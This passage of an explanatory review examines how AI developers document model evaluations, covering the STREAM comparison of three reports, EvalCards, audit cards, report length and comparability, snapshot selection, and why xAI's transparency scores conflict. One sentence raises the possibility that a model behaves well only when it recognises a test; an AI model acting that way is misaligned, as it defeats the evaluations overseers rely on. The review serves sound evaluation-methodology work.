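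The researchers' summary covers 23 criteria. Sixteen were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, even partly. Each report did much worse alone than the three combined. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot by copying one another's documentation practices.

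The researchers also give three examples of how a missing detail can change what a score means.

Readers of the o3 report needed to know that OpenAI had used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which might hide a difference between models. On that version, in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators ran a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The creators recommend the harder version, but OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation because it came out after the report.

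The same detail matters for comparisons over time. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released more than a year after o3, scored 0.58, apparently on the harder version. A reader who compared that score with o3's 59% could wrongly conclude that models had stopped improving at virology.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The researchers point out that the virology comparison is flawed because the experts took the harder version of the test and Gemini took the easier one.

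Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. Readers could not tell whether answering them required simple facts or detailed plans. One example with the dangerous parts removed would have helped, with little risk that later models would learn the test from their training data.

Three reports are a small sample, and all of them are old for this field. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. STREAM's first version also leaves out uplift trials and red teaming, which have since become more important than benchmarks to some developers' decisions.

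### Scattered results and unnamed testers

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of scattered results by proposing a short summary for each model. An EvalCard lists the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability, as well as the languages tested. EvalCards are separate from Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name.

When the researchers tried to fill in EvalCards for three existing models, they found many gaps. Google's documents for Gemini Flash 2.0 gave scores on 13 benchmarks, including 89.7 on MATH, but the researchers couldn't determine the metric or the prompting method for any of them. The Qwen3 announcement mentioned training in 119 languages, but the benchmarks for the version they examined covered only 63. An EvalCard would make such gaps easy to see, though nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers choose better.

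An audit card, as described in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), records who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Readers need these facts to interpret a reassuring result. Testers who find no dangerous behaviour in three days with the safeguards on have shown much less than testers who find none in a month with the safeguards off.

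The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each subject 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Developers wrote some of the reports and outside testers wrote others, so outside testers don't necessarily disclose these details either.

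### Long reports with few tests in common

Adding all these details would lengthen reports that are already long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take about 33 hours.

The writers also give an average of about 30,700 words, but only for "system cards". It cannot apply to all 22 documents, because 22 × 30,700 is about 675,000, which is more than the total. If the total covers just the cards, the average for the whole collection is about 21,600 words. At most 15 of the 22 can be system cards averaging 30,700 words, so the rest must be much shorter model cards. The higher average fairly describes the long reports from companies such as Anthropic, but not a typical card.

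The length of these reports is more of a problem because readers can't turn to the same few tests in each one. Some developers report dozens of tests and others only a handful, and Campsie and colleagues found relatively little evidence that lets readers compare two releases directly. Even when two reports include the same benchmark, the developers may have used different questions, scaffolds or amounts of reasoning.

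Some of the differences are justified, because developers have to replace saturated tests and may invent new ones for risks that existing tests miss. However, each replacement makes new models harder to compare with old ones. Developers could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for one or two releases. They could also agree on a small set of tests with fixed prompts and settings, and report any tests of their own separately.

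### From results to a conclusion

A long report can still fail to explain why its results support the developer's conclusion. For example, a developer may describe a hundred tests and then call the risk low without showing how it weighed them or which results would have led it to a different conclusion.

How a developer uses its tests also affects what the results prove. Suppose it tests up to ten snapshots of a model during training and releases the first that passes. If a snapshot with a hidden fault has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the chances are independent, at least one of ten faulty snapshots will pass about 65% of the time. The released snapshot's results would look the same in a report if it had been the only one tested. Readers therefore need to know how many snapshots the developer tested and whether it used the same tests to guide training.

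More test results cannot rule out the possibility that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, so the developer has to explain why it thinks the model could not or would not do this.

Defenders of long reports answer that outsiders need the details to find faults. McCaslin and colleagues argue that science is credible because others can examine, repeat and build on results. For example, OpenAI's o3 report stated which version of the virology test it used, so the researchers could work out why the two models' scores might have tied. They would have had much less information from the 59% score alone.

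This is a good reason to publish the details, but reports should still include the missing argument, which would add very little length. STREAM asks developers to explain how their evidence supports their conclusion and to state which results would have led to a different one. None of the three reports in the comparison described such results concretely enough to meet the criterion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not say how it would combine the results. A developer could write, for example, that it would have raised the risk rating if the model had beaten experts on two of three named tests. If it published this rule before testing began, readers would also know that it had not chosen the rule to fit the results.

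### Why xAI ranks near the top and near the bottom

Single scores for a company's transparency, which busy readers may prefer, can conflict badly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated xAI among the most transparent developers, at about 80%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in the same month, ranked xAI joint last.

| | Mamirov and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
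|---|---|---|
| xAI's score | About 80% | 14 out of 100 |
| Scorers | Three language models, by majority vote | Researchers |
| Evidence | Results of automated web searches | A report that the researchers compiled and checked |
| Weights | 45% for safety tests and critical risks, 15% for training data | One point for each of 100 indicators |
| Effort | Less than $3 for 50 models | About a year for 13 companies |

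The results conflict partly because the Atlas and the Index weight topics differently. A company that published everything the Atlas covers except information about its training data, hardware, software and energy use would score 80% in the Atlas, because those topics are worth 20%. In the Index, training data and computing power are worth 29 points. Another 12 points are for how people use the model and what effects it has, which the Atlas does not measure. A company that disclosed nothing in these areas could score at most 59 in the Index.

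Part of the remaining gap arises because the two projects looked at different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the model behind xAI's score in the Index. The Atlas examined the card for the later Grok 4.1. That card concentrates on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses, the subjects to which the Atlas gives the most weight.

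The Index also has stricter scoring criteria than the Atlas. To earn the point for basic model information, a company must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. According to Stanford CRFM, xAI earned no points for model information. The Atlas splits similar facts into separate fields, so a company can earn credit for the version number and release date without disclosing the model's size. The language models that score the Atlas rate information only as detailed, brief or absent, so the scores depend heavily on how those models classify each disclosure.

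The Atlas in particular warrants caution. Mamirov and colleagues do not compare the language models' judgments with those of human scorers, and a vote among three models cannot correct mistakes they share. The paper refers to 23 subsections in its scoring system, but its table lists 36. Campsie and colleagues described Grok 4.6, a later model, as the first Grok with any kind of extensive documentation, which fits the Index's low score better than a score of 80%.

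One clear advantage of the Atlas is that it costs less than six cents a model, so anyone could repeat it after every release. By contrast, the Index's score for xAI was still for Grok 3 after newer models had replaced it. The Atlas's method would be more useful if researchers first tested it on the companies in the Index, using the same indicators and documents, and published how often the language models' scores matched people's.

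Until then, readers should look at the scores for particular subjects before trusting a total. A publisher that wants to know where a company got its training data learns almost nothing from a score of 80% if most of the points are for safety tests. A security team may care much more about those tests than about the company's water use, but the Index gives water use as much weight as an evaluation of the model's risks.
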